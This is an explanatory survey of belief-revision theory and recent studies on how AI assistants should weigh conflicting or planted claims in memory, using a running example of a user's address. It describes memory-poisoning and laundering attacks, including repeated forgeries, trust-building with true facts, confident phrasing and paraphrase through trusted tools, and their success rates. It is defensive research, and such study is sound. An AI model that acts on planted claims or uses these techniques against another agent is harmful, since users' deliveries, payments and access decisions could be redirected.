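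The theory does not specify which claims are credible. In David Makinson's version, *screened revision*, the agent protects a core of beliefs and rejects any claim that contradicts them. An assistant could protect Ana's date of birth this way. Fermé, Konieczny and colleagues (2023) apply a similar limit to updates. Katsuno and Mendelzon's method assumes that any situation can change into one where the new statement is true, but a credibility limit rules out unrealistic changes. Ana can move from Leeds to Bristol, but her birthplace cannot change from Leeds to Bristol. A statement that she was born in Bristol is therefore either false or a correction of an old mistake, and the assistant can rule out genuine change.

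Other versions allow something between belief and refusal. In *selective revision*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, the agent may accept part of a statement. Given an email that Ana has moved to Bristol and wants her bank statements sent to a new address there, it might believe only that she has moved. *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (Garapa, Fermé and Reis, 2023) adds a middle level of credibility. When a claim falls at that level, the agent gives up the belief it contradicts but doesn't adopt the claim. Ana's assistant would no longer have a view on whether she lives in Leeds and would have to ask her where to send the parcel. That seems sensible for an honest but doubtful report, but it also makes the agent an easier target for an attacker who only wants to cause trouble, because a half-credible lie is enough to remove a true belief.

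An agent may later accept a claim it first refused to believe, if it learns something that makes the claim more plausible. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (Booth and Varzinczak, 2026) gives the example of someone who hears that their five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles and puts the claim on hold, but finds it easy to believe after learning that the king visited a local school that day. Similarly, an assistant that has refused to believe that Ana has moved might accept it on learning that she has a new job in Bristol. Honest people often mention such explanations in passing, but a competent forger can supply them too, so the agent has to ask where the explanation came from as well as whether it fits.

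In the basic version of credibility-limited revision, a refused claim changes nothing, so the agent keeps refusing it however often it is repeated. Booth, Fermé and colleagues, in *Credibility-Limited Improvement Operators* (2014), consider this too drastic. They describe an amateur painter who thinks a new painting is poor but hears it praised by one person after another. At first the painter's opinion doesn't change, then the painter starts to accept that the painting might be good, and after that one more compliment is enough to convince them. In their method, a refused claim becomes a little more plausible each time, until it is credible and the agent believes it. They build on Konieczny and Pino Pérez, in *Improvement Operators* (2008), who dropped the success postulate and required only that the agent eventually believe a claim if it is repeated enough times.

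Schwind, Everaere and Konieczny (2026), in *Truth-Tracking by Iterated Belief Change*, ask whether methods like these lead to true beliefs, a question that research on belief revision has mostly neglected. They point out that an agent bound by the success postulate ends up with a false belief whenever its latest input is false, even after hundreds of true ones. Their alternative adds a fixed number *x* to the rank of every situation in which the input is false. With *x* = 1, this is the calculation in the Bristol table. In their experiments, an agent using this method usually reaches the truth fairly quickly. They prove that it eventually does so if each input is more likely to be true in the actual situation than in any other given situation. An attacker who writes most of what the assistant reads about Ana's address can break that condition.

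### Choosing which observations to give up

In *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations*, Hunter and Delgrande (2011) let the agent reconsider its whole history instead of judging only the newest statement. The agent alternates between actions, whose effects it knows, and observations. They extend the litmus test that Boutilier discussed by supposing that the paper may not be litmus paper. The agent believes that it is, dips it, and sees that it stays white. If the agent revises only its present beliefs, it may conclude that it is holding white litmus paper, which is impossible after dipping. Hunter and Delgrande have it work out what must have been true before the dip. It concludes that the paper was never litmus paper, and it still doesn't know what is in the beaker.

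This handles a mistaken starting belief. To handle mistaken observations, Hunter and Delgrande give every observation a number for its reliability. When the observations cannot all be true, the agent discards no more than it must and keeps the most reliable when it has a choice. It discards an observation entirely instead of weakening it. If several choices are equally good, a cautious agent can leave them all open.

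Suppose Ana says she lives in Leeds, but a thousand web pages place her in Bristol. Her assistant rates her remark as more reliable than any of the pages, so it keeps the remark and discards them all. Here, unlike in the ranking model, weak reports can never add up to outweigh a strong one, which stops an attacker who relies on volume. But it also means that a thousand honest, independent reports can't correct a single mistake from a source the agent rates slightly higher.

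If the agent rates later observations as more reliable than earlier ones, Hunter and Delgrande's method gives priority to recent information, as the previous view does. They use this setting for the rest of their paper, but call it a convention to simplify the exposition and note that others have criticised it. They also assume that every change in the world results from an action the agent knows about, but most changes in a user's life don't. If Ana truthfully says in January that she lives in Leeds and in June that she lives in Bristol, an assistant that doesn't know she moved would have to reject one statement as false.

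### Surprising claims that are true

People's most important news is often the least expected. Ana may tell her assistant once that she is getting divorced or that she has diabetes, and she is unlikely to keep repeating it until the assistant believes her. Meanwhile, it goes on suggesting anniversary presents or sugary recipes.

The ranking model can avoid this if the agent chooses its numbers well. Ana would hardly ever announce a divorce that wasn't happening, so a false announcement from her might have rank 4 instead of 1. A single remark then outweighs a starting rank of 3. The theory doesn't provide these numbers, which depend on the speaker and the subject, but models of source reliability try to estimate them. Credibility-limited revision has more difficulty because, in its basic form, the set of credible claims doesn't record who made each claim. It therefore treats news of the divorce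 the same way whether it comes from Ana or from a stranger's web page.

Rejecting surprising claims is also a weak defence against tampering, because the attacker chooses the claim and can pick a plausible one. A forger who wants Ana's parcels can say she has moved from Leeds to Bristol, as many people do, and an assistant that refuses only extraordinary claims will believe it. The rule catches careless forgers, but it also rejects genuine changes that are surprising, and those may be the ones that matter most to the user.

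### An attacker who repeats the claim

An attacker can also overcome the assistant's disbelief by repeating a claim. In the Bristol table, anyone who can put four sentences in front of the assistant can change its belief. A higher starting rank only increases the number of sentences needed, and sentences are easy to produce. Improvement operators are defined so that an agent eventually believes a claim it is told enough times. In the ranking model, this follows from a condition that Boutilier and colleagues call *credibility*, which requires a report to be more likely in every situation where it is true than in any where it is false.

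When Booth and colleagues explain why repetition should count, they have independent sources in mind, and repeated reports from one source are not independent. But their operators take only a sequence of sentences as input, so four copies of one email have the same effect as matching reports from four separate witnesses.

The ranking model can represent the difference if the agent gives up the Markov assumption. Suppose a first false email about Bristol has rank 1, but the agent expects a forger who has sent one to send more, so each further email has rank 0. Before the agent subtracts anything, Leeds has rank 1 and Bristol has rank 3 after one email, and these ranks are the same after a hundred, so the assistant still believes that Ana lives in Leeds. The same applies to the questionnaires. Once the agent has identified a consistent exaggerator, it learns nothing new from a third answer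 of $60,000.

The credibility condition may fail. Boutilier and colleagues imagine a survey in which people who earn over $100,000 usually leave the salary question blank, while those who earn $90,000 often claim to earn $100,000. Each answer of "$100,000" should then make the agent more confident that the salary is $90,000. Something similar may happen on a channel open to strangers. Suppose that forgers send emails about a new address just as often whether or not Ana has moved, and that Ana would never announce a move by email. Such emails are then no evidence that she has moved, and the assistant shouldn't change its mind however many it receives.

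To use either reply, the agent must know which reports share an origin. It may find the same planted claim in an email, in its own summary of that email, and on a web page that copied it, and laundering makes these look like separate sources. An attacker may also write from several accounts. Good provenance records help identify the copies but not the extra accounts.

What the agent is unsure about also matters. If four messages from Ana's account, sent on different days, give her home as Bristol, the repetition makes a typing error or a joke much less likely, but it does little to rule out that somebody else has been using the account.

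### What language models do with a false observation

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, an ICML 2026 study, tested how language models treat a doubtful report, which none of these theories describes. It used agents that answer questions by alternating between reasoning and calls to a search tool. The questions came from HotpotQA, where an answer usually requires facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The researchers started from runs in which the agent had answered correctly. They replaced one tool output that the answer depended on with a corrupted version, then let the agent continue and left later outputs uncorrupted. They did this 3,175 times, with three models and six kinds of corruption.

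The agents still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the runs that the researchers judged. In 54.8% they did so without explicitly acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong, so they reached the correct answer and acknowledged the error in only about a third of runs. The choice of model mattered most. GPT-4.1 reached the correct answer 94–98% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 71–78%, though both are now old models. The agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but usually didn't notice when it was wrong and fluently written, as a planted sentence about Ana's move would be.

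One false observation therefore seldom decided the answer, whereas it would for an agent bound by the success postulate. But the test made recovery easier than it would be for Ana's assistant. No later tool call was tampered with, and the questions concerned public facts that a model may have learned in training, unlike Ana's address.

The silent recoveries would also be a problem for an agent with a memory. Suppose the assistant reads a planted document, finds better evidence and sends the parcel to the right address without mentioning the conflict. When it later summarises the session, nothing in the conversation marks the document as unreliable. The false address may enter the belief store, and the assistant has no reason to be more careful with the next document from the same source.

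Other experiments measure how often a false report replaces a correct belief. *ToolGate* (2026) studied agents that answer questions about images using tools. In 309 cases the agent had the right answer before the tool gave it a wrong output, and in 43 of them (13.9%) it switched to a wrong answer. Agents can do much worse when the falsehood is deliberate. When a tool falsely reported that an object in the picture was absent, the agent's belief that the object was there fell sharply, and a prompt telling it to be sceptical only partly restored that belief.

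*When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the damage occurred mainly when the model already had better support for its own answer than the tool could be expected to provide. In terms of the Bristol table, a report worth one rank was overturning a belief protected by three ranks. The paper's remedy is to protect the model's answer in those cases and let the tool correct it in others. A general instruction to trust tools less would be cruder and could worsen the opposite fault, belief inertia. Wang, Leong and colleagues use that term in *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), which found that agents acting in an environment often overlook what they observe there.

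## The view that the source should decide how much a statement counts

A forger can deceive an assistant that judges statements only by their content, so the assistant should also consider who made them. To do that, it has to know how far to trust each source and how to treat a statement whose source it no longer knows.

### Believing a source only on what it can tell apart

Hunter (2014), in *Belief Revision and Trust*, filters new information before applying AGM revision. In his example, a doctor tells a patient that they have a viral infection and that the jewel in their necklace is not a diamond. The patient should believe the first claim and ignore the second, because doctors can tell sick people from healthy ones but have no special knowledge of jewels.

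Hunter represents trust by grouping together situations that the agent doesn't trust the source to tell apart. The doctor has two groups, one where the patient is sick and one where the patient is healthy, and each includes situations where the diamond is real and situations where it is fake. The agent widens each report from the doctor to cover every situation that shares a group with one where the report is true, so "You are sick and the diamond is fake" becomes "you are sick". The agent then applies standard AGM revision to the widened report. A patient who believed that they were healthy and owned a real diamond will now believe that they are sick and still own a real diamond.

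The agent learns nothing from the source if it puts every situation in one group, and believes whatever the source reports, as AGM requires, if it gives each situation its own group. Most of an assistant's sources fall between these extremes. An airline that thanks Ana for flying "home to Bristol" knows whether she flew there but not whether she lives there, so the assistant should record the flight and keep Leeds as her home.

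When two sources the agent trusts on a subject contradict each other, there may be no situation that fits both reports. Hunter deals with this by replacing the groups with distances between situations. The more the agent trusts a source to tell two situations apart, the greater the distance between them. The agent then accepts the report it trusts most.

The method mainly concerns sources that lack knowledge, not ones that lie. A forger may know exactly where Ana lives. The assistant can still ignore forgers by putting all situations in one group for any channel they use, but it will then also ignore honest people who use that channel.

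### Revising trust along with belief

Hunter's agent needs to know in advance how far to trust each source. Singleton and Booth (2022), in *Who's the Expert?*, describe an agent that works out whom to trust from the reports it receives. Suppose a reliable blood test shows that patient 1 has a condition. Dr A then says that patient 2 has it too, and Dr B disagrees. The agent has no reason to prefer either doctor until it learns that Dr A had earlier said patient 1 did not have the condition. It may then conclude that Dr A can't diagnose this condition, and believe Dr B about patient 2.

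An assistant could reason the same way about Ana. If a fitness app placed her in York on a day when she was certainly in Leeds, the assistant has reason to doubt the app when it later places her in Bristol.

Singleton and Booth's agent treats every report as *sound*, which means true as far as the source's expertise goes. A sound report from an expert on the subject must be true, so if a report turns out to be false, its source was not an expert. The order in which reports arrive makes no difference, so the agent can withdraw its trust in Dr A however late the evidence comes.

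Two of their assumptions exclude most tampering. The first is that sources are honest and make false reports only through lack of expertise. The second is that a source's expertise never changes, although they note that it would be natural to let it change if the reports concerned different times. So an email account that Ana has used for years would keep its good record even after someone broke into it. The agent also needs a source it can trust completely, like the blood test, and for most facts about Ana, only Ana could be that source.

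### The odds formula for witnesses

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, use probabilities instead of logic. They describe each source with two numbers. The first, *p*, is the probability that the source reports a claim if the claim is true, and the second, *q*, is the probability that it reports the claim if it is false. A perfect truth-teller has *p* = 1 and *q* = 0. A *randomizer*, which decides what to report by tossing a coin, has *p* = *q*. If *n* independent sources of the same quality all report a claim, then:

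odds after the reports = odds before × (*p*/*q*)ⁿ

The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. For a randomizer, *p*/*q* is 1, so its reports don't change the odds.

Suppose Ana lives in either Leeds or Bristol, and the assistant starts with even odds. A source with reliability *r* names the right city with probability *r* and the wrong one with probability 1 − *r*, so each report multiplies the odds for the city it names by *r*/(1 − *r*). If the source's reliability is 0.9, each report multiplies the odds by 9. After four such reports of Leeds, the odds that she lives there are 9⁴, or 6,561, to 1.

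Now suppose reports of Bristol start to arrive on a weaker channel. How many reports it takes to make Bristol the more likely city depends on how reliable the assistant thinks that channel is.

| Reliability of the reports of Bristol | Each one divides the odds for Leeds by | Reports needed to overturn Leeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 11 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 22 |
| 0.55 | 1.22 | 44 |
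| 0.51 | 1.04 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 1 | No number is enough |

If anyone can write to the channel, a rating of 0.51 gives little protection, because 220 sentences take almost no effort to produce. With a rating of 0.5, the number of sentences makes no difference.

A rating below 0.5 causes a different problem, because each report then counts against what it claims. If the assistant rates web pages at 0.2, a page that places Ana in Leeds divides the odds for Leeds by 4. Seven pages that correctly say she lives in Leeds would convince it that she lives in Bristol. An attacker who knew the rating could make the assistant reject a true statement by planting it on web pages. To prevent this, the assistant should treat such a source as uninformative.

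The formula assumes that the sources are independent. Given where Ana lives, the chance that one source reports Bristol must not depend on what the others report. If 22 web pages all copied one original, they should count as a single report, and the odds for Leeds fall only to 4,374 to 1. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) fixes the lineage of every input source before the policy under test runs. An assistant reading the open web isn't given that lineage and must estimate which pages share an origin.

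Independence matters even more when there are many possible answers. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* describes a crime with ten equally likely suspects, one of them called Smith. Suppose two witnesses each name the culprit with probability 0.4 and otherwise pick one of the other nine at random. Each witness is wrong more often than right, but if both name Smith, the probability that Smith is guilty rises from 10% to 80%. This is because honest mistakes are spread over nine people, so two witnesses seldom make the same one. The forger, however, puts the same Bristol address in every report, so an assistant that applied the formula for honest witnesses to these reports would greatly overrate their agreement.

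### When the agent does not know how reliable a source is

The formula needs *p* and *q*, which an assistant rarely knows. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares two models in which the agent revises its trust in a source and its belief in the claim at the same time.

In the first, which Bovens and Hartmann published in 2003, a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer, and the agent doesn't know which. Let *H* be the probability of the claim before the report, *T* the probability that the source is reliable, and *a* the probability that a randomizer would make this report. After the report, the two probabilities are:

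new *H* = *H*(*T* + (1 − *T*)*a*) / [*H*(*T* + (1 − *T*)*a*) + (1 − *H*)(1 − *T*)*a*]

new *T* = *HT* / [*HT* + (1 − *T*)*a*]

Suppose the assistant gives Ana's move to Bristol a probability of 10% and receives an email about it from an unfamiliar sender, with *T* and *a* both at 50%. It now gives the move a probability of 25%, but its trust in the sender falls from 50% to 17%, because the email said something unlikely. If other independent senders report the same thing, trust recovers:

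| Independent senders who report the move | Probability that Ana has moved | Trust in each sender |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 17% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | 90% | 60% |

McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, agrees that independent witnesses can restore each other's credibility in this way, but argues that an improbable report doesn't always damage it. We don't trust someone less for reporting the winning number of a fair lottery, even though that number was very improbable. It was improbable only because it was specific, and the same is true of Ana's new house number. The model gives the right result here if *a* is also small, as it should be, since a randomizer would be just as unlikely to produce that number. An assistant that left *a* at 50% would distrust anyone who gave it a full address.

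Setting *a* to 1 can also represent a forger, who would report the move whether or not it had happened. The first email then raises the probability of the move from 10% to 18%, and further emails from the same sender leave it there, as in the ranking model. With *a* at 50%, repetition would eventually convince the assistant.

But a patient attacker can exploit how the model updates trust. The agent's trust in a source rises whenever the source reports something the agent already considers more likely than *a*. Suppose an unfamiliar sender mentions five unrelated facts about Ana that the sender could have found on her public profiles, and the assistant is already 95% sure of each. Its trust in the sender rises from 50% to 96%. If the sender then writes that Ana has moved to Bristol, the assistant gives this a probability of 85%, instead of the 25% it would have given at its initial level of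 trust.

The second model, by the philosopher Erik Olsson, represents the agent's trust in a source as a probability distribution over how reliable the source might be, from always right to always lying. The agent can learn that someone is a liar, which isn't possible in the basic version of the first model, but it can also wrongly conclude this about an honest source. If its average estimate of the source's reliability falls below one half, it treats the source's reports as evidence against what they claim. Olsson's model also treats repeated reports from one source as independent, for computational reasons, so each further email from the same sender would count as new evidence.

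Merdes and colleagues conclude from simulations that neither model solves the *bootstrapping problem* of working out whom to trust when an agent's only evidence about its sources is what they report. An assistant can partly avoid this problem because it knows, independently of those reports, which channel each statement came through.

### A test in agent memory

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) tests Bayesian updating in a memory system called Nous. For each attribute of a person, Nous stores a probability for every value it has encountered and updates these probabilities when a new statement arrives.

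The Bayesian update did not help at first. Singh tested Nous on 385 questions about three long conversations from LoCoMo, a standard memory benchmark. When he replaced the update with last-write-wins, the score given by a language model judge rose from 69.6 to 72.5. One reason is that people in these conversations seldom contradict their earlier statements. The other is that Nous gave every statement the same reliability, so it mostly followed whichever value was recent or frequent.

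Singh then tested the update alone, on artificial sequences of true and false reports. With equal reliabilities, it scored 67.1 out of 100, while last-write-wins scored 73.5. With the true reliability of each report's source, it scored 100, compared with 74.3 for last-write-wins and 48.2 for a rule that picks the most frequent value.

To supply the missing ratings, Singh had a language model estimate reliability from a speaker's wording. Words like "maybe" and "I think" lowered the rating, and "confirmed" and "definitely" raised it. Confident statements averaged 0.95 and hedged ones 0.23. On four kinds of realistic scenario, Nous with these ratings again scored 100, against 67 for last-write-wins and 90 for a language model that read all the original statements in order. On a fifth kind, where the true statements were hesitant and the false ones confident, Nous scored 0 and last-write-wins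 scored 42.

An attacker can create the fifth kind of scenario at will. When Singh phrased planted claims in an authoritative style, as in "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified", the language model rated them at 0.96. Singh therefore gave each channel a maximum rating and took the lower of two numbers:

reliability = min(rating of the channel, rating of the wording)

A hesitant statement in a trusted channel still receives a low rating, but confident wording can't raise a web page's rating above the limit for web pages. Singh tested the rule on a true belief supported by four trusted statements, planting up to 50 false statements on a channel rated 0.2. The table shows how often the planted claim replaced the true belief.

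| Method | 1 planted claim | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-write-wins | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority of stored statements | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Bayesian, rated by wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bayesian, with channel limit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The planted claims succeeded every time once Singh gave them the same rating as the trusted ones, so the defence came from the channel ratings and not from Bayes' theorem. The defence held for channels rated up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55, which fits the odds table for Leeds and Bristol.

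That limit applies when there are only two possible values. Nous divides the remaining probability among all the other values, as if false reports scattered like those of the honest witnesses to the crime. With ten possible cities, a report rated 0.2 assigns 0.2 to the city it names and about 0.09 to each of the others, so it counts in favour of its claim. In this case, 22 planted reports rated 0.2 would outweigh four trusted ones rated 0.9. A safe rating for a channel therefore depends on the number of possible answers, which is large for a question such as someone's home town.

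The scenarios and attacks were synthetic, and Singh assigned the channel ratings in advance. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a study of how language models choose between conflicting facts from different sources, distinguishes *presumed credibility*, which is based on general assumptions about a kind of source, from *reputed credibility*, which is based on what third parties say about the source. Singh's channel ratings are a form of presumed credibility. A single rating for email is crude, because Ana's landlord and a stranger both use it, and each is more reliable on some subjects than others.

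### What the limits cost honest sources

The rule that stops a planted claim also stops a true one that arrives the same way. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel rated 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average. It was 88% where only a few reports conflicted, but 21% where there were many false ones. If Ana's new landlord emails her the tenancy agreement for a flat in Bristol, her assistant may keep sending parcels to Leeds. Hossain and colleagues found the same problem with their rule of accepting statements only from the user's own channel.

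Old reports also keep their full weight, as they do in the ranking model, so after Ana moves, her four statements about Leeds still give it odds of 6,561 to 1. Nous therefore lets a belief fade if nothing confirms it, by gradually mixing its probabilities with an equal spread over all the values. When the mixture is half and half, the odds for Leeds fall to about 3 to 1, and a single report of Bristol rated 0.9 can overturn them. Three reports rated 0.6 can also overturn them, where an attacker previously needed 22. Fading therefore helps an attacker who waits as well as a user who has moved. Singh's LoCoMo tests never triggered fading, so the study provides no evidence on how well it works.

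### How a planted claim loses its source

Channel ratings only help if the assistant can still trace a statement to its original channel. When Singh passed the planted claims through a tool that Nous rated highly, they took on the tool's rating and succeeded every time, but they never succeeded if they kept the low rating of their original channel. Singh simulated keeping the original rating but didn't build a system that can follow a claim through every tool, which Singh considers the hard part of the defence.

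*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways to launder a claim. The agent may paraphrase an untrusted page into its own notes. A trusted tool may return text that an attacker wrote, as when Ana's calendar shows an invitation from a stranger. Or an attacker may plant the same claim in several places, so that the copies seem to confirm each other.

Summaries can remove the speaker's doubt as well as the source. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, a remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion to admin. Both stored the promotion as a plain fact in all five phrasings tested, while a control that kept the original words did not. A third product, Zep, never turned "probably an admin" into a fact, but it turned statements with "rumor has it" into facts for 11 of 12 people.

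Kwon then tested how five language models used such a memory when deciding whether to grant Alice access to files. Alice wasn't an admin. If the memory was a flat statement that she was, or one falsely attributed to a "system of record", all five granted 81% of the test requests. If the claim was attributed only to a user, four of the models still granted 79–81%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 granted 47%. If the memory included the word "probably", the two Claude models granted nothing and the other three granted 24–40%. Most of the models were a generation or more old, but the newer GPT-5.4 also discounted "probably". With "reportedly", however, four of the original five granted as many requests as they did with a flat statement.

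Summaries that leave out a user's doubt undermine a system like Nous if it rates the summary's wording instead of the user's. Singh's rating model gives hesitant remarks about 0.23 and confident ones about 0.95. If Ana says she might be moving to Bristol and the summary records that she is moving there, most of the doubt is lost before the system rates the statement. The assistant should therefore rate a statement when it first reads it and store the rating with the entry.

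This can go wrong even without an attacker. In another of Kwon's tests, Alice really had been an admin but lost that status in a session the memory system did not receive. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model in this test, wrongly granted access in 69% of cases with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the correction came up in the same session, both systems stored it and the error rate was zero. An assistant that has shortened "Ana is staying in Bristol for now" to "Ana lives in Bristol" has the same problem when she leaves.

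Even with an "unverified" tag next to the stored claim, models granted 28–52% of requests on the basis of a planted memory in Mem0. An instruction not to trust the memory stopped the wrong decisions, but it also made the models refer every request to a person when the memory was correct. Telling the summarising model to keep the speaker's doubts worked better and cut wrong grants from 45% to 10%, but it can't stop an attacker who writes confidently from the start. To guard against such an attacker, Kwon recommends that no important decision rest on a single memory. When the models could also consult a reliable staff directory, they made no errors. Kwon's scenarios were all constructed, so they don't show how often this happens in practice.

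### Keeping a record of what each memory came from

If a source written beside a claim has little effect on how a language model treats the claim, something outside the model has to enforce the distinction between sources. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes software that does this by attaching a cryptographic signature to each memory entry to prove who wrote it. A signature alone can't stop laundering, because an assistant that summarises a planted email really is the author of the summary. The software therefore also records which earlier entries were in the model's context when it wrote the new one, and gives each a weight from 0 to 1 estimating its influence on the new entry.

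Each entry has a trust level from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, so higher numbers are less safe. A new entry takes the highest number among its strong parents, those whose weight exceeds a threshold. If a planted email has level 3 and strongly influenced a summary, the summary also has level 3, and so does any later note that draws strongly on the summary. The assistant can still recall and discuss these entries, but a separate check blocks sensitive actions that depend on them, such as sending an email or transferring money.

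Ouyang and Hou compare MemLineage with no defence and with signatures alone, against three attacks. Signatures alone stopped the simplest attack, in which an outsider writes an entry directly, but not the other two, in which the planted content ends up in an entry with a valid signature. MemLineage stopped all three. The test used fixed attacks and no live model, so it shows that the mechanism works as designed but doesn't measure how often it would succeed in use. In a small trial with GPT-5.3 Codex, an undefended agent carried out the attacker's action in 5 of 20 runs, and an agent with MemLineage did so in none.

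The weak point is the estimate of influence. Suppose an assistant rewrites a planted claim five times, and the weights of the successive links are 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the last link doesn't count as strong, so the fifth version has no strong parent. MemLineage treats such entries as trusted, so the assistant could use that version to direct Ana's parcels. A developer can make MemLineage treat them as untrusted instead, but this blocks more legitimate entries. The simplest setting, which Ouyang and Hou used in their main test, gives full weight to everything the assistant had retrieved instead of estimating influence. This setting can't lose track of where a claim came from, but it also marks a note as untrusted when an email was in the context but didn't influence the note.

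### Letting the origin decide what a memory may do

Louck argues that no defence should rest on a memory's content or on a record of its derivation that an attacker can break. Either can make a planted claim look trustworthy after laundering. Louck's own system, TMA-NM, labels each entry with its origin when it arrives. The label depends on the channel and never on the text, and it fixes what the entry may authorise:

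- Content from outside, such as a web page or a stranger's email, may authorise nothing.
- The agent's own notes may inform its answers but not authorise an action.
- Statements from the user or from a trusted tool may authorise actions.

Anything the agent derives from outside content keeps the outside label, as does the output of a trusted tool if any of its input came from outside. A planted email about Bristol therefore can't authorize the agent to redirect a parcel, no matter how many times it is summarized.

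Information from outside can be genuine, so TMA-NM provides two ways to act on it. Two independent trusted sources can confirm the claim, or the user can approve the specific action. Each approval works once and only for the exact details approved. If Ana agrees to send one parcel to Bristol, nobody can use her approval to send a second parcel or change the address.

Louck tested several defences on eight language models, none of them current. The table shows how often the attacker's action went through.

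| What the defence relies on | Direct attack | After laundering |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84% | 68% |
| Content | 0% | 68% |
| Derivation records | 0% | 47% |
| Origin (TMA-NM) | 0% | 0% |

All four also allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. When a legitimate action rested only on outside content, TMA-NM always asked the user first. In a separate test, Louck had a language model score memories for signs of malice and tried different thresholds. The threshold that stopped every laundered attack also blocked every legitimate action, and the strictest one that allowed every legitimate action still let through 26% of attacks.

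To support the general argument, Louck had a program search every reachable state of a simplified agent with three memory slots. When the agent relied on content or derivation records, the program found that an attack could succeed by planting a claim, having the agent paraphrase it, and waiting for the agent to act. None of the 3,270 states was unsafe when the agent relied on origin.

The zeros for TMA-NM follow more from its assumptions than from the experiments. Louck assumes that every origin label is correct, and the rule then forbids the actions that the test counts as successful attacks. The comparison with derivation records is also less clear-cut than it appears in the table. Louck models them as a system that loses the link to the source when the agent paraphrases, but MemLineage keeps that link even in its simplest setting, and TMA-NM also needs information about what the agent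 was reading when it wrote a note. The two systems are most alike when both treat everything in the agent's view as an influence.

This caution causes a problem for an assistant that reads constantly. If Ana says in the chat that she has moved, and the assistant has a web page open when it summarises the conversation, her statement goes into a note labelled as coming from an outside source. To avoid this, the assistant should store her words in a separate entry, labelled as hers, before it writes the summary.

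TMA-NM also doesn't settle what the assistant should believe. It controls actions, and Louck states that planted content can still bias the agent's answers. Ana's parcel would go to Leeds, but the assistant might recommend restaurants in Bristol. This is a reasonable compromise for many purposes, because a wrong recommendation does her little harm and she can correct it. TMA-NM suits beliefs that lead to payments or deliveries better than beliefs about Ana's tastes or opinions, which are seldom used to authorise an action but influence almost every answer.

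The defence also depends on how independent its trusted sources are. Louck tested attacks in which the attacker controlled some of them. Controlling one source had no effect, because the system requires two. Controlling two unrelated sources let 67% of attacks through, and requiring three sources reduced this to zero. When the two sources shared an owner or a data source, a system that only counted sources failed 67% of the time, while one that checked for shared ownership treated them as a single source and let no attacks through. Ana's bank and her employer may seem to confirm her new address independently, but they don't if both took it from the same forged form. If her assistant later discovers the forgery, it will also need to find every belief that came from it, which it can do only if it has kept the reasons for its beliefs.

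## The view that an agent should keep the reasons for each belief

When an assistant reads that Ana has moved to Bristol, it often has too little evidence to decide whether the statement is genuine. Better evidence may arrive weeks later, when her new landlord writes or when she asks why a parcel went missing. An assistant that has recorded why it holds each belief can wait for that evidence, because it can undo a wrong decision by withdrawing what it concluded from the statement and keeping the rest. If it had stored only its conclusions, it would have to guess which ones to withdraw.

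A record of reasons also limits what an attacker can gain. Any rule for judging statements on arrival will sometimes accept a forgery. If the assistant discovers the forgery later, it can use the record to remove every belief that followed from it, including those that don't mention Bristol.

Theorists disagree about whether the reasons for a belief should still matter once the agent holds it. *Revising Deductive Knowledge and Stereotypical Knowledge in a Student Model* (Huang, McCalla and colleagues, 1991) gives the example of a mathematics tutoring program that assumes anyone who can subtract can also add. The program believes that a student can subtract, so it concludes that the student can add, but then it finds out that the student can't subtract. On the *coherence* approach, which includes AGM, the program keeps believing that the student can add, because this contradicts nothing and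 the program should change its beliefs as little as possible. On the *foundations* approach, it drops the belief because the only reason for it is gone.

The foundations approach suits an assistant that may have read a forgery. Suppose the assistant concluded from an email that Ana needs a dentist in Bristol, then learned that the email was forged. The belief doesn't contradict anything else it knows, since Ana could live in Leeds and have a dentist in Bristol, but the assistant no longer has any reason to hold it.

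### Doyle's system

Doyle (1978), in *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance*, describes a program that stores reasons on behalf of another program, which does the reasoning. Each possible belief is a *node*, and each reason for it is a *justification*. In its main form, a justification has two lists of other nodes, and it is valid if the agent believes everything on the first list and nothing on the second. A node with a valid justification is IN, meaning the agent believes it, and any other node is OUT. If "Ana lives in Bristol" is OUT, the agent lacks a valid reason to believe it, but that doesn't mean it is false.

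The second list lets the agent assume something until it learns otherwise. For example, the assistant can believe an email is genuine as long as it has no reason to think the email is forged. Doyle calls a belief an *assumption* if it depends on missing knowledge in this way.

Suppose Ana said in January that she lives in Leeds, and an email now states that she moved to Bristol in March. The assistant could record its beliefs like this:

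| Belief | Reasons for it | Valid unless the assistant believes that |
|---|---|---|
| The email is genuine | The email arrived | The email is forged |
| Ana still lives where she did in January | Her January statement | She has moved |
| Ana lives in Bristol | The text of the email; the email is genuine | – |
| Ana lives in Leeds | Her January statement; she still lives where she did | – |
| Ana needs a Bristol dentist | Ana lives in Bristol | – |

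Ana has only one home, so the third and fourth beliefs contradict each other. The program responds with *dependency-directed backtracking*, which traces the contradiction through the justifications to the assumptions underneath it. Here, those are that the email is genuine and that Ana hasn't moved since January. The program records a *nogood*, a note that the two can't both be true. It then gives the agent a reason to believe either that Ana has moved or that the email is forged, so one of the two assumptions goes OUT. The nogood remains after the contradiction is resolved, so the agent won't combine the two assumptions again.

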